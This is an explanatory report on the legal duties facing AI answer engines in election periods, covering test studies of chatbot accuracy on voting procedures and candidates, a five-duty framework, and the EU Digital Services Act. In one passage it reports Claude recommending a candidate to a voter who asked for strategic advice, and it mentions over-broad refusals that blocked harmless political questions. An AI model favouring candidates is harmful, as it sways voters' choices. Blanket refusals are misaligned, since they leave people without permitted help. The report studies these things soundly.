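# Legal and regulatory duties on AI answer engines during election periods

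## Answer engines, election periods and the kinds of legal duty

An AI answer engine is an online service that writes its own answers to questions asked in ordinary language, often using web pages it has just retrieved. Examples include ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and the AI summaries that Google and Bing put above their search results. Voters ask these services about elections, and legislators, regulators and the companies themselves have begun to set rules for the answers. The rules apply to the provider, the company that offers the engine to the public. Some apply all year, while others apply only in an election period, the time just before and after a vote, whose length varies from law to law.

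The length of the election period matters because American states may close voter registration as early as thirty days before a federal election. A rule that took effect two weeks before the vote would be too late for anyone whom an answer engine had already given the wrong registration deadline.

Most concerns about answer engines during election periods involve two kinds of question. One is factual, such as "What is the last day I can register?" The correct answer depends on the voter's state, the upcoming election, and often whether the voter registers online, by post or in person. The other kind, such as "Who should I vote for?", has no right answer, and the worry is that the engine will offer one anyway.

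### From a question to an answer

Every answer engine is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to produce plausible new text. The learning stops at a date called the model's knowledge cutoff. A model that relies only on this training may therefore answer the registration question with the deadline from the previous election, or with one set by a law that the state has since changed, and the outdated answer will read as smoothly as a correct one.

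Web search is the usual remedy, but the engine does not always search. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test of how often two versions of its model Claude did so. Staff wrote over 200 questions about the US midterms, on topics such as candidates, voting procedures and dates, and worded each in three ways. One version searched the web for 92% of the prompts and the other for 95%. Anthropic considers this a good result, and it probably is, but it still leaves 5% to 8% of prompts without a search.

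When the engine does search, the software first turns the voter's question into search queries, as *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (2025) describes. The registration question makes a poor query because it names neither a state nor an election. If the software guesses the missing details from the user's location, a student at an out-of-state college can get the wrong state's deadline, and a voter asking about November can get the date for a primary.

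The search then returns a few top-ranked pages, which may themselves be poor sources. The same study found that answers to US political questions cited primary sources only 25% to 45% of the time, compared with 60% to 65% for Japanese ones. About 30% of citations went to "low-barrier" sources, sites where almost anyone can publish, which gives an attacker an easy way to plant text for the engine to pick up. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that four popular engines cited AI-generated pages in answers on topics that included politics.

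The next step is extraction. *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) treats this as a separate stage, in which the software strips each page down to text the model can use. In the version that *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities* describes, the model writes its answer from summaries of the pages. Extraction can lose details. For example, if an election office lists one deadline for registering online and a later one for registering in person, a summary that keeps only the later date would mislead people who planned to register online.

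The model then combines what it has into a single reply, and may mix a 2024 page with a 2026 one or fill a gap from its training data. It adds citations as it writes. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a reference to a particular web address that the platform identifies as supporting the answer. But *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that a link can appear beside a statement that the linked page doesn't support. A voter may therefore see the address of an official election website next to a date that appears nowhere on it.

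Providers also set their own rules. A company can train the model to treat political views evenly, add standing instructions to every conversation (a "system prompt"), place a banner next to the answer, or switch the AI off for a whole topic. It can also use a chosen data source instead of the open web. Since October 2026, ChatGPT has drawn on registration and deadline data that the nonprofit Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026).

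Rules about refusing can be so broad that they block harmless questions, or so narrow that users can get around them by rephrasing. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who had once got a flat refusal from ChatGPT on politics. In September 2026, ChatGPT replied that it should not tell Johnson how to vote but could compare candidates on criteria he chose. Johnson spent hours on the ballot with it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Claude went further with a voter named Taylor, who was torn over the Los Angeles mayoral primary and wanted to stop the Republican. When Taylor sharpened an earlier question and asked for strategic options, Claude advised voting for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman.

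A wrong answer rarely shows which step produced it. In October 2026, researchers at the Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, found that Claude gave registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones, according to NPR reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic disputed parts of the study. The error could have come from outdated training data, an old web page or an inaccurate summary. Outsiders usually cannot tell which, because providers don't disclose how their systems choose sources and write answers. The next section covers how often such errors happen.

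### Why an answer is neither a link nor a post

Lawmakers drafted most online election rules with two other things in mind, the search result and the social media post.

A traditional search engine returns a ranked list of pages that other people wrote. A voter looking for a deadline picks a page and can see who published it, and if the date is wrong, the publisher is at fault. An answer engine picks and reads the pages itself, then gives the voter a single text. Because the provider's system composed that text, it does not fit easily within safe harbours, the rules that shield a service from liability for content that others supplied. The provider's role in composing the text also leaves open whether an answer engine counts as a search engine under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argues that it should count as one.

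In principle, voters can still click through and check an AI answer. *Google users are less likely to click on links* (Lieb, 2025) found from March 2025 data that people clicked on links less when an AI summary appeared. The survey evidence is less clear. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) reports that across 27 countries, 4% of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search and 17% for social media. But only 9% of those people use chatbots for news, so more than four in ten of the people who do say they click through regularly. They are also more likely than search or social media users to say they do it to verify what they read. People tend to overstate such habits in surveys, but these answers suggest that some still check. Only 20% of US adults think it is easy to verify AI-generated information,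 according to *State of the Facts 2026* (AP-NORC, 2026).

An engine's answer differs even more from a social media post. A post has a human author (or at least an account), many people see the same words, and it stays at one address, so a rival campaign can rebut it and a court can order its removal. An answer has one reader and leaves nothing to take down, and the next voter to ask the same question may get different wording or a different date. States United Democracy Center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* reports that ChatGPT and Google's AI failed to give complete and consistent answers to common voter questions. An election official who wants to know what answers voters are getting has to ask the engine, without knowing what each voter had already typed.

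A chatbot's answer can depend heavily on what the voter has typed. Johnson had told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. A post does not adjust to its reader in that way. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may select material that reinforces a person's existing leanings, so that people "leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

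### How many voters ask

About half of US adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily, according to a February survey for the Pew Research Center (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). About four in ten adults use them to search for information. Fewer say they get news from them. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 15% of adults said they got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% a year earlier, while 65% said they never did. Worldwide, the Reuters Institute puts weekly use of chatbots for news at 10%, up from 7%, with much of the growth in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

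An even smaller share of people use chatbots for election information. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, three weeks before the midterms, 8% of US adults told Pew they were using chatbots for this. Of these users, 76% wanted candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard. The two example questions were equally common. According to Fingerlakes1.com's *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 40% asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail, and 40% wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Each group is about 3% of all adults, or some eight million people, though the estimate is rough because it rests on 427 respondents.

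Far more people come across AI answers without looking for them. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 77% of US adults see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. That figure covers searches of all kinds, and election searches may differ. When Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, ran a quick test in June, Google's default search still left AI text out of its election results, while Gemini and Google's separate AI Mode did respond. The share of adults who see AI election answers lies somewhere between 8% and 77%, and nobody seems to have measured it.

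Although some people ask the second question, about 63% of US adults said in a spring 2026 poll that they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for, according to Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026).

OpenAI has disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature averages 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, but this figure includes people who don't use it to search for election information.

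### Five duties

The rules that lawmakers, regulators and companies have written for these services impose five kinds of duty. A risk assessment duty requires the provider to study in advance how its engine could harm an election and to reduce that risk. An accuracy duty forbids false information, or requires care to avoid it. A provenance duty requires the provider to disclose that AI made the content, or to show where the claims come from. A deferral duty requires the engine to send the voter to an election authority, either instead of answering or alongside the answer. An abstention duty bars the engine from ranking, recommending or favouring parties or candidates, even when the user asks it to.

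| Duty | "What is the last day I can register?" | "Who should I vote for?" |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test how often the engine gets deadlines wrong, and fix the causes | Test whether the engine leans towards some parties, and reduce the lean |
| Accuracy | Give the right date for this voter | Get the facts about candidates right; the choice itself cannot be true or false |
| Provenance | Disclose that AI wrote the answer, or show the page behind the date | The same, with sources for claims about each candidate |
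| Deferral | Link to the election office | Link to the official candidate list; no authority can supply a choice |
| Abstention | Nothing | Name no favourite, however the user rephrases |

The duties of accuracy and deferral apply mainly to the registration question, and the duty of abstention applies only to the question of whom to vote for. A law that imposes only one of the five duties can therefore fail to cover one of the two questions. Under a law that required only accuracy, an engine could state every deadline correctly and still tell Taylor to vote for Bass.

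The duties also differ in what counts as a breach. A duty of process requires the provider to take certain steps, whatever any single answer says. Under a duty of result, the provider is in breach if an answer gives even one false date, however careful the provider was. Risk assessment is purely a duty of process. Abstention is normally a duty of result, since a single recommendation breaches it. Accuracy can be either, depending on whether the law forbids false answers or only requires reasonable care. Provenance and deferral are usually duties of result too, and breaches are easy to check because the label or link is either present or missing.

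Anthropic's search test would probably satisfy a regulator enforcing a duty of process, because the company tried hundreds of prompts, measured the outcome and published the numbers. But a voter whose question was among the 5% or 8% that did not trigger a search could still have received an old deadline from the model's memory, and only a duty of result would make that answer a breach. However, an engine that handles millions of questions, each with a small chance of error, is nearly certain to breach a strict duty of result eventually, so its provider's safest course may be to stop answering election questions. That might not leave voters better off, since some would turn to worse sources.

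Rules also differ in how firmly they bind. A provider that breaks a binding law can face a fine or a court order. Official guidance sets out what a regulator thinks a provider should do. Ignoring it is not in itself an offence, but the regulator may count that against the provider when judging whether it has met the underlying law. A voluntary accord is a set of public commitments that companies sign but are not legally bound to keep, and a company that breaks its commitments faces mostly bad publicity.

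A company's own policy is weaker still, because the company can change it alone and at any time. Much of what American voters saw in 2026 came from such policies, including ChatGPT's feed of registration data and the banner that directs Claude's users to TurboVote, a voter information service run by Democracy Works. Perplexity opened an election information hub in November 2024 with data from Democracy Works and the Associated Press, but Bernard found that it was no longer active by June 2026.

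## How often answer engines give voters wrong information

In tests before the November 2026 midterms, the share of election answers rated bad ranged from 0% to 90%. The tests covered largely the same engines, so most of this variation comes from differences in method. Researchers asked different questions, accessed the engines in different ways and, above all, disagreed about what counts as a bad answer.

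### What counts as an error

An answer engine can give a voter a false, outdated or incomplete answer, or no answer at all. An outdated answer is false because it gives a date or rule that was correct for an earlier election. An incomplete answer is accurate but leaves out something the voter needs, such as a second deadline. The narrowest useful definition of an error is a statement of fact that contradicts the official record on the day the engine gives it. This definition includes false and outdated answers but not omissions or refusals.

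The most careful grading scheme is in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online manipulation. The researchers first wrote a full correct answer to every question from official sources, including exceptions and pending changes in the law. A language model then flagged possible problems in each reply, and seven analysts did the grading. They marked an answer incomplete if its core was right but a voter following it could still miss a deadline, lose a ballot or get turned away. They marked it inaccurate if it contradicted the reference answer, invented a requirement, or presented as automatic something that depends on the voter's circumstances. Outdated answers had their own category.

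### Questions about how to vote

De la Fuente's team tested six models in June 2026 with web search switched on. For each of ten states, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five loaded ones based on false claims. They asked each model every question in English and Spanish, for a total of 2,400 prompts. Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were inaccurate. The table shows each model's share of accurate and complete answers.

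| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84% | more than 20 points lower |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66% | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 38% |

De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% of the English answers could seriously mislead a voter, counting only the outdated and inaccurate ones. That seems low by their own definitions, because they called an answer incomplete only if someone relying on it could run into trouble. Including the incomplete answers brings the risky share closer to 29%, though some of the omissions they describe are minor.

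The ranking is rough because the team asked each question only once, and models' answers vary between attempts. The team also tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the election safeguards in the consumer apps, but typed the questions into Meta's chatbot by hand. They chose states with recent rule changes, lawsuits or controversies, so the results probably overstate the national error rate. The difference between Grok and Claude means little, but chance is less likely to explain the gap of more than 20 points between GPT-5.5 and the bottom four.

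Many of the errors involved laws that had changed. In Arizona, voters whose signatures on mail ballots couldn't be verified in 2026 had five calendar days after the election to fix the problem, until Sunday, November 8. Every model except Gemini gave the older limit of five business days, which would have run until Tuesday, November 10. In Minnesota, models often said that the witness for an absentee ballot must be a registered Minnesota voter or a notary, although any adult US citizen has qualified since 2024. Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, a day late. Some answers also suggested that anyone may hand in another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

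Results from later in the campaign look similar. Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* presents the Dewey Square study that uncovered the wrong Michigan deadlines, which was commissioned by Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search products. By late October they had 151,872 answers about 63 close races.

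In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics stated something outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to the polls on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates and policies, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error.

Accuracy depended more on the engine than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to voting questions about one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, and Microsoft gave NPR a general statement. ChatGPT also did much better than Claude in de la Fuente's test, which was run four months earlier with different questions, so the gap is less likely to be peculiar to one study.

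States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries. In September and October 2025, researchers asked how to register to vote and when the primary and general elections were in six states. They found a factual error in 6.9% of 216 Google answers and 8.2% of 281 ChatGPT answers. In January and February 2026, they collected 402 more answers to a wider set of questions, mostly about Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania, and found factual errors in 0% of them.

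Part of that improvement is an artefact of a change in Google's answers. Around February 2, Google began replacing its written election summaries with bare lists of links, which contain no claims that could be false. All 79 answers the researchers collected through a signed-in Google account took this form, as did many of those collected without signing in. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so the fall in its error rate from 8.2% to zero looks like real progress, at least on simple questions about three states.

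### Questions about who is on the ballot

A voter's ballot depends on their address, so it is harder to get right than a statewide deadline. The Washington Post asked six popular chatbots for guides to every race and candidate, using addresses in every US county, and analysed more than 3,000 replies (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*).

The widely repeated 48% is the share of guides that did not say which congressional district the address was in. Wilkins (2026) explains this in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, although the article ran under a line announcing "a nearly 48-percent error rate". Of the guides that named a district, 22% named the wrong one. Overall, about 11% of the guides gave the wrong district, 41% the right one and 48% none.

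Claude and Amazon's Alexa+ were wrong most often, for more than one address in five. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity were wrong least often, but only because they usually named no district. Ranking engines only by false statements therefore favors engines that leave out the district, even though every voter had a House race on the ballot.

Some other mistakes were about which races were being held and who was running. ChatGPT said Missouri had a US Senate race when it did not. Alexa wrongly said Senator Chuck Schumer's New York seat was on the 2026 ballot. Claude said it could "confirm" two candidates for the Senate in Wyoming, but they were running for state treasurer and state superintendent of public instruction.

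Schaul and Duncan traced some errors to websites that appeared to be AI-generated. ChatGPT put an address in Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong district after citing a small site whose owner called himself "just a guy with a laptop." He has since fixed the mistake. Several states, including Texas and California, had also redrawn their districts, which may explain some of the other district errors.

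The 3,000 guides amount to roughly one per county, so a county with a few hundred voters counts about as much as Los Angeles. Small counties usually fall within one district, while large ones are split among several, so a sample weighted by voters might have shown a higher error rate.

Amazon said it had found the cause of the errors and had paused Alexa's voter guides. Microsoft said it was looking into the results. Google said its systems check claims against trusted data. OpenAI said it fixes problems once it learns of them, and both OpenAI and Anthropic pointed to their partnerships with Democracy Works. Perplexity declined to comment, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, did not respond. The partnerships may not have covered what the Post asked about. ChatGPT's feed, for instance, supplies registration data and deadlines, while a voter guide needs data on districts and candidates.

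States United Democracy Center also reports that ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers about races for governor, and Google's written summaries did so in 44.4%. The test was strict, because leaving out a fringe candidate counted as much as leaving out the favourite. Most of the omissions were in answers about Arizona, where at least nine people had declared and others were still filing.

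Answer engines can also repeat false information that has fooled other sources. On October 20, the firm Wedgewood Polls admitted to fabricating its survey data. By then, its numbers had appeared in AI answers about 15 midterm races, according to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026). The New York Times and other poll aggregators had also picked them up.

### What has changed since 2024

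Early tests gave much worse results. AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics (2023) found that Microsoft's Bing Chat often attributed its errors to news sources that had reported the story correctly, and that its answers did not improve as an election approached. In early 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, a collaboration involving the newsroom Proof News, had election officials and other experts rate 130 answers from five models. The project's *Seeking Reliable Election Information* (2024) reports that the raters judged 40% of the answers harmful and 39% incomplete. Half were inaccurate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI doesn’t have all the answers* (2024), and even the best-known model, GPT-4, was wrong about one time in five. Meta's Llama 2 told Californians that they could vote by text message and made up a service for doing so. Nevada has allowed same-day registration since 2019, but four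 of the five models said voters there could not register in the last weeks before an election, according to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*.

These results can't be compared cleanly with 2026 because the sample was small, the questions were different, and the testers used developer interfaces. Still, the typical failure seems to have changed. Engines now usually search the web before answering an election question, and more of their errors involve outdated rules or missing details. They still make some things up, as the Missouri Senate race shows.

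The results of any single test also go out of date quickly. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) describes near-daily tests of 12 models through that campaign. The models' answers changed over time and in response to hints about who was asking. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, argue for continuous monitoring for similar reasons. Google's switch to bare links partway through the States United study supports their case.

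### Why the figures differ so much

Forum AI, which has experts grade chatbot answers, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. One of Forum AI's own experts wrote in the Anchor Change newsletter *voters are using ai to fact check* that the tools were "getting it wrong nearly every time". That phrase doesn't make clear that most of the failures involved bias or sourcing.

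| Test in 2026 | Subject | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| States United Democracy Center, January–February | Voting and candidates, mostly three states | 0% | False statements, with many answers that were only links |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI, published May | Elections in general | 36% | At least one factual error |
| Same test | Same | 90% | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources |
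| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | How to vote, ten states, in English | 12% | Outdated or inaccurate |
| Same test | Same | 29% | The same, plus incomplete |
| Gardner, October | How to vote | 13.9% | Outdated or inaccurate |
| Same test | Same | 5.9% | Could mislead a voter |
| Schaul and Duncan, published October | Guides by address | 22% | Wrong district, among guides that named one |

The two studies that asked mainly about voting procedure and counted only false or outdated statements of fact found error rates of 12% and 13.9%. These are probably the best available estimates for an English-speaking voter with an ordinary question, though they are averages across engines that differ a great deal.

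Web search accounts for some of the variation. In de la Fuente's test, only about a third of the answers that cited no source were complete, most likely because the model had not searched. Once a model did search, the number and type of sources made little difference. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which gave 867 citations, 95% of them to government sites, and Gemini, which gave 2,648, 38% of them to government sites.

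The answers also depend on how a voter words the question. Utah asks mail voters to write four digits of an identification number on the ballot envelope, but officials can fall back on the signature if the digits are missing. When the researchers asked directly about this rule, 10 of 12 answers explained the fallback. When they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, as a voter who didn't know about the rule would have to, 9 of 36 answers mentioned the digits and only 4 mentioned the fallback.

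State rules made a large difference too. Pennsylvania had the best English score, with 82% of answers accurate and complete. In Ohio, where the rules are more conditional and had recently changed, the figure was 52%, and 28% of answers were outdated or inaccurate.

All six models did worse in Spanish than in English. Overall, 71% of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55% in Spanish, and omissions accounted for nearly two-thirds of that gap. Only 42% of answers to the Spanish version of "Can I vote by mail?" were complete, 35 percentage points fewer than in English. Gardner reports that 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

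European tests have found similar problems. Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025) reviews monitoring of European elections from 2023 to 2025. It reports "alarming inaccuracies" in what chatbots told voters, with significantly higher error rates in languages other than English. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) tested when Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini block questions about the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. It covered ten languages and found major inconsistencies between them. A later section covers Dutch tests of voting advice.

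Most of these tests also used blank accounts, but many real voters have accounts with a history. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) ran 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the midterms from identical search results. Only a short stored note about the user varied. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources carrying misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. Hagar used an open research system, so the effect could differ in ChatGPT or Gemini.

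### Whether voters end up worse informed

These error rates don't show whether voters would have done better without the engine, because people also misread official websites, land on old pages and get bad advice from relatives. The best evidence on this comes from *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025), which reports randomised trials with 2,858 people in the UK. Some participants looked into political issues with a chatbot, while others searched the web themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, to about the same extent.

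That is serious evidence against the claim that chatbots leave the public misinformed, but it doesn't resolve the concern about deadlines. The trials measured knowledge of political issues, where a person who learns nine correct facts and one wrong one is still better informed overall. Other correct answers don't make up for a wrong registration deadline, which can cause a voter to miss the real one.

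The engines also usually reject false claims in users' questions. In de la Fuente's test, they rejected the false or misleading claim in 91% of the loaded English questions and affirmed it in about 1%. They did best on well-known fraud stories that journalists had already debunked, so they might do worse on a new local rumour.

A system built to inform voters may do better than a general chatbot. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes a voter guide that drew on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. In an experiment during the 2024 election with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas, people who used the guide rated it accurate and unbiased. They also reported choosing candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely than a comparison group did. But users' ratings can't replace a check against official records, because a voter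 who has the wrong date usually doesn't know it.

### The errors that a legal duty would most need to reach

Answer engines often make mistakes about who is on the ballot, but the ballot itself partly corrects them. A voter who has studied the wrong House race will still get the right ballot at the polling place. That voter has wasted time and may make a poorly informed choice, but the vote counts. An incomplete list of candidates does more harm to the candidates it leaves out.

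Mistakes about procedure are worse because voters often discover them too late. About eight million US adults were using chatbots for questions about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each had asked one question and 5.9% of the answers could mislead, they would have received nearly half a million potentially misleading answers. The true number could be very different, since it depends on which engines people used and how many acted without checking. None of the tests tracked whether real voters lost their vote.

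The harm a procedural error can do depends partly on whether it makes the rules seem looser or stricter than they are. An Arizona voter who trusted the old signature rule could have turned up two days late. Many models also gave the answer that Pennsylvania would reject a mail ballot just for a missing or wrong date on the envelope, which stopped being true after a 2025 court ruling. That error mostly makes people more careful, but overly strict answers can also keep people from voting. A Minnesotan with no registered voter or notary at hand might have given up on an absentee ballot, and a Nevadan who believed the 2024 answers might have stayed at home.

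Omissions are the hardest errors for a law to cover. A ban on false statements would cover the 12% of English answers that were outdated or inaccurate in de la Fuente's test, but not the 16% that were incomplete. It would miss more in Spanish, where omissions were the main problem. An engine that correctly told a Spanish speaker how to request a mail ballot but left out the deadline would still comply with the ban.

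## The European duty to assess and reduce election risks

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires only the largest online services to study how they could harm elections and to reduce the risks they find. This duty would cover anything that could mislead voters, whether false statements or omissions.

The duty governs how a provider assesses and reduces election risks, so a single wrong registration deadline does not put the provider in breach. A provider could be in breach if it never tested for wrong deadlines, or if it found them and did nothing.

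### From a user count to an audit

The duty depends on how many EU users a service has. Every online search engine must publish its average number of monthly EU users at least once every six months, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. Once the figure reaches 45 million, about a tenth of the EU's population, the European Commission can designate the service as a very large online search engine (VLOSE). Social networks and marketplaces of that size become very large online platforms. The provider counts its own users, and the Commission publishes the number without vouching for the method, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

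The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the provider. Under Article 34, the provider must assess the "systemic risks" that come from the design or use of its service and related systems. These include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes". The DSA doesn't define "systemic". An engine that gives the wrong polling date to everyone who asks in Dutch probably poses a systemic risk, while a single wrong answer presumably doesn't.

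The provider must repeat the assessment every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) warns that this will be harder for AI companies than for older services, because their models and features change quickly and they have little guidance. For example, an update that makes an engine search the web less often could suddenly raise its error rate, but it isn't clear whether such an ordinary update would require a new assessment.

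Article 35 then requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the provider has found. The provider chooses the measures. If its tests show the engine giving outdated deadlines, it could buy a feed of official data, make the engine search before every election answer, or replace the answer with a link to the election authority.

Under Article 37, an independent auditor checks the provider's compliance every year. A poor assessment can itself be a breach. In May 2026 the Commission fined the shopping site Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products. But a provider doesn't have to publish its risk assessment until three months after it receives the audit report. If the duties start in January 2027 and the first audit takes a year, the first assessment might not be public until spring 2028.

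In theory, researchers can look sooner. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the two routes Article 40 gives them. Researchers vetted by a regulator can request a company's internal data to study systemic risks. Others, including those at nonprofits, can get data publicly accessible on the service's interface. The vetted route matters much more for an answer engine, because almost nothing an engine writes is public. A vetted researcher might request data on how often an engine searched the web before answering questions about a national election, which no outside test can establish reliably. AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Progress has otherwise been slow. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight applications, and the applicants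 had withdrawn six of them.

### What the Commission recommends for elections

The DSA lets the European Commission publish guidelines on how to reduce a particular risk. In March 2024, before that June's European Parliament elections, it published guidelines on election risks. Its *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) apply to national and European elections, and also to local elections and referendums if the provider's own assessment finds a risk there.

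The Commission recommends having the measures in place one to six months before an electoral period and keeping them for at least a month afterwards. That is early enough to help with most registration deadlines, but it could leave little time for a newly designated service. If a country's electoral period opened in March 2027, a provider whose duties began in January would have about a month to get its measures working, even with the minimum one-month lead time.

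The guidelines contain two lists of measures on generative AI, one for services that people can use to create misleading content and one for services that spread it. The second list is mostly about deepfakes and posts, so an answer engine falls mainly under the first. The table shows the measures on the first list and two general measures that matter for answer engines.

| Measure | What the Commission recommends | Closest of the five duties |
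|---|---|---|
| Reliable sources | Base election information on sources such as electoral authorities as far as possible, and cite them accurately | Accuracy |
| Visible sources | Show the specific sources behind a written answer where possible, or give users another way to check it | Provenance |
| Marking | Make AI content detectable, for example with watermarks or metadata | Provenance |
| Error warnings | Warn users that answers may be wrong and suggest checking an authoritative source | Deferral |
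| Official information | Give voters official details on how and where to vote, through panels, banners or links | Deferral |
| Testing before release | Have staff and outside experts try to make the system fail on election topics, keep records, and release it in stages | Risk assessment |
| Monitoring | Measure the accuracy of election answers, keep tracking it, and act on the results | Risk assessment |
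| Misuse filters | Block prompts that break the provider's own election rules | Risk assessment |
| Post-election review | Check whether the measures worked, and publish a version of the findings | Risk assessment |

Monitoring is probably the most useful of these for voters, because it is the most likely to catch answers that a recent rule change has made outdated. But the Commission did not set a pass mark or define an error, so a provider can choose a measure that makes its system look more accurate, such as one that counts false statements but ignores omissions.

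The recommendation on sources covers the accuracy of quotations and references as well as the choice of pages, so it would apply to citations that don't support the text beside them. But the wording is soft. Providers should "make efforts" and rely on official sources "to the extent possible".

It is less clear what a warning must include. The Commission wants it to suggest an authoritative source, and a permanent line under the chat box saying that the AI can make mistakes does not give voters one. A provider could still argue that such a line is enough.

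Watermarks matter less for answer engines. They help people recognise a fake video of a candidate, but someone typing a question into ChatGPT already knows that a machine is answering. The EU's AI Act has separate labelling rules, which a later section covers.

The Commission also recommends adapting the measures to local languages and election rules, and employing people who know them. This addresses a weakness of answer engines, which tend to do worse in languages other than English.

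None of the measures on generative AI imposes an abstention duty. The closest is a general recommendation that providers show their content moderation does not affect the equality of candidates. An engine could comply with every measure in the table and still name a favourite party. Its provider would have trouble explaining in its risk assessment why this had no foreseeable effect on the election, but an objection on that ground would rest on Articles 34 and 35, with little support from the guidelines.

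### How much force the guidelines have

Article 35 is binding, and the guidelines are the Commission's advice on how to comply with it. A provider may take other measures, but it "must prove to the Commission that the measures undertaken are equally effective", according to the March 2024 press release reproduced in CDE Almería's *Commission publishes guidelines for the mitigation of systemic risks online for elections*.

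That sentence appears in the press release, not in the guidelines. There, the Commission describes the measures as best practices and accepts that the right ones depend on the service and its risks. The press release may therefore overstate the legal position, and a court might not accept that a provider must prove its compliance merely because it ignored a recommendation. The guidelines still matter in practice, because the Commission can demand information from a provider whose measures it doubts and can open a formal case. A provider that has departed from the guidelines will therefore want to have test results ready.

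A provider might show no AI answers about elections and instead send every voter to the official website. It would then have little need to monitor the accuracy of its election answers, and it could cite the absence of errors as evidence that its approach works at least as well. The Commission might respond by asking where those voters went next for information.

Following the guidelines does not guarantee legal compliance either. The Commission offers to review a provider's measures before or after an election, but it does not treat its feedback as a finding of compliance and has reserved the right to change its reading of Article 35 as it learns more.

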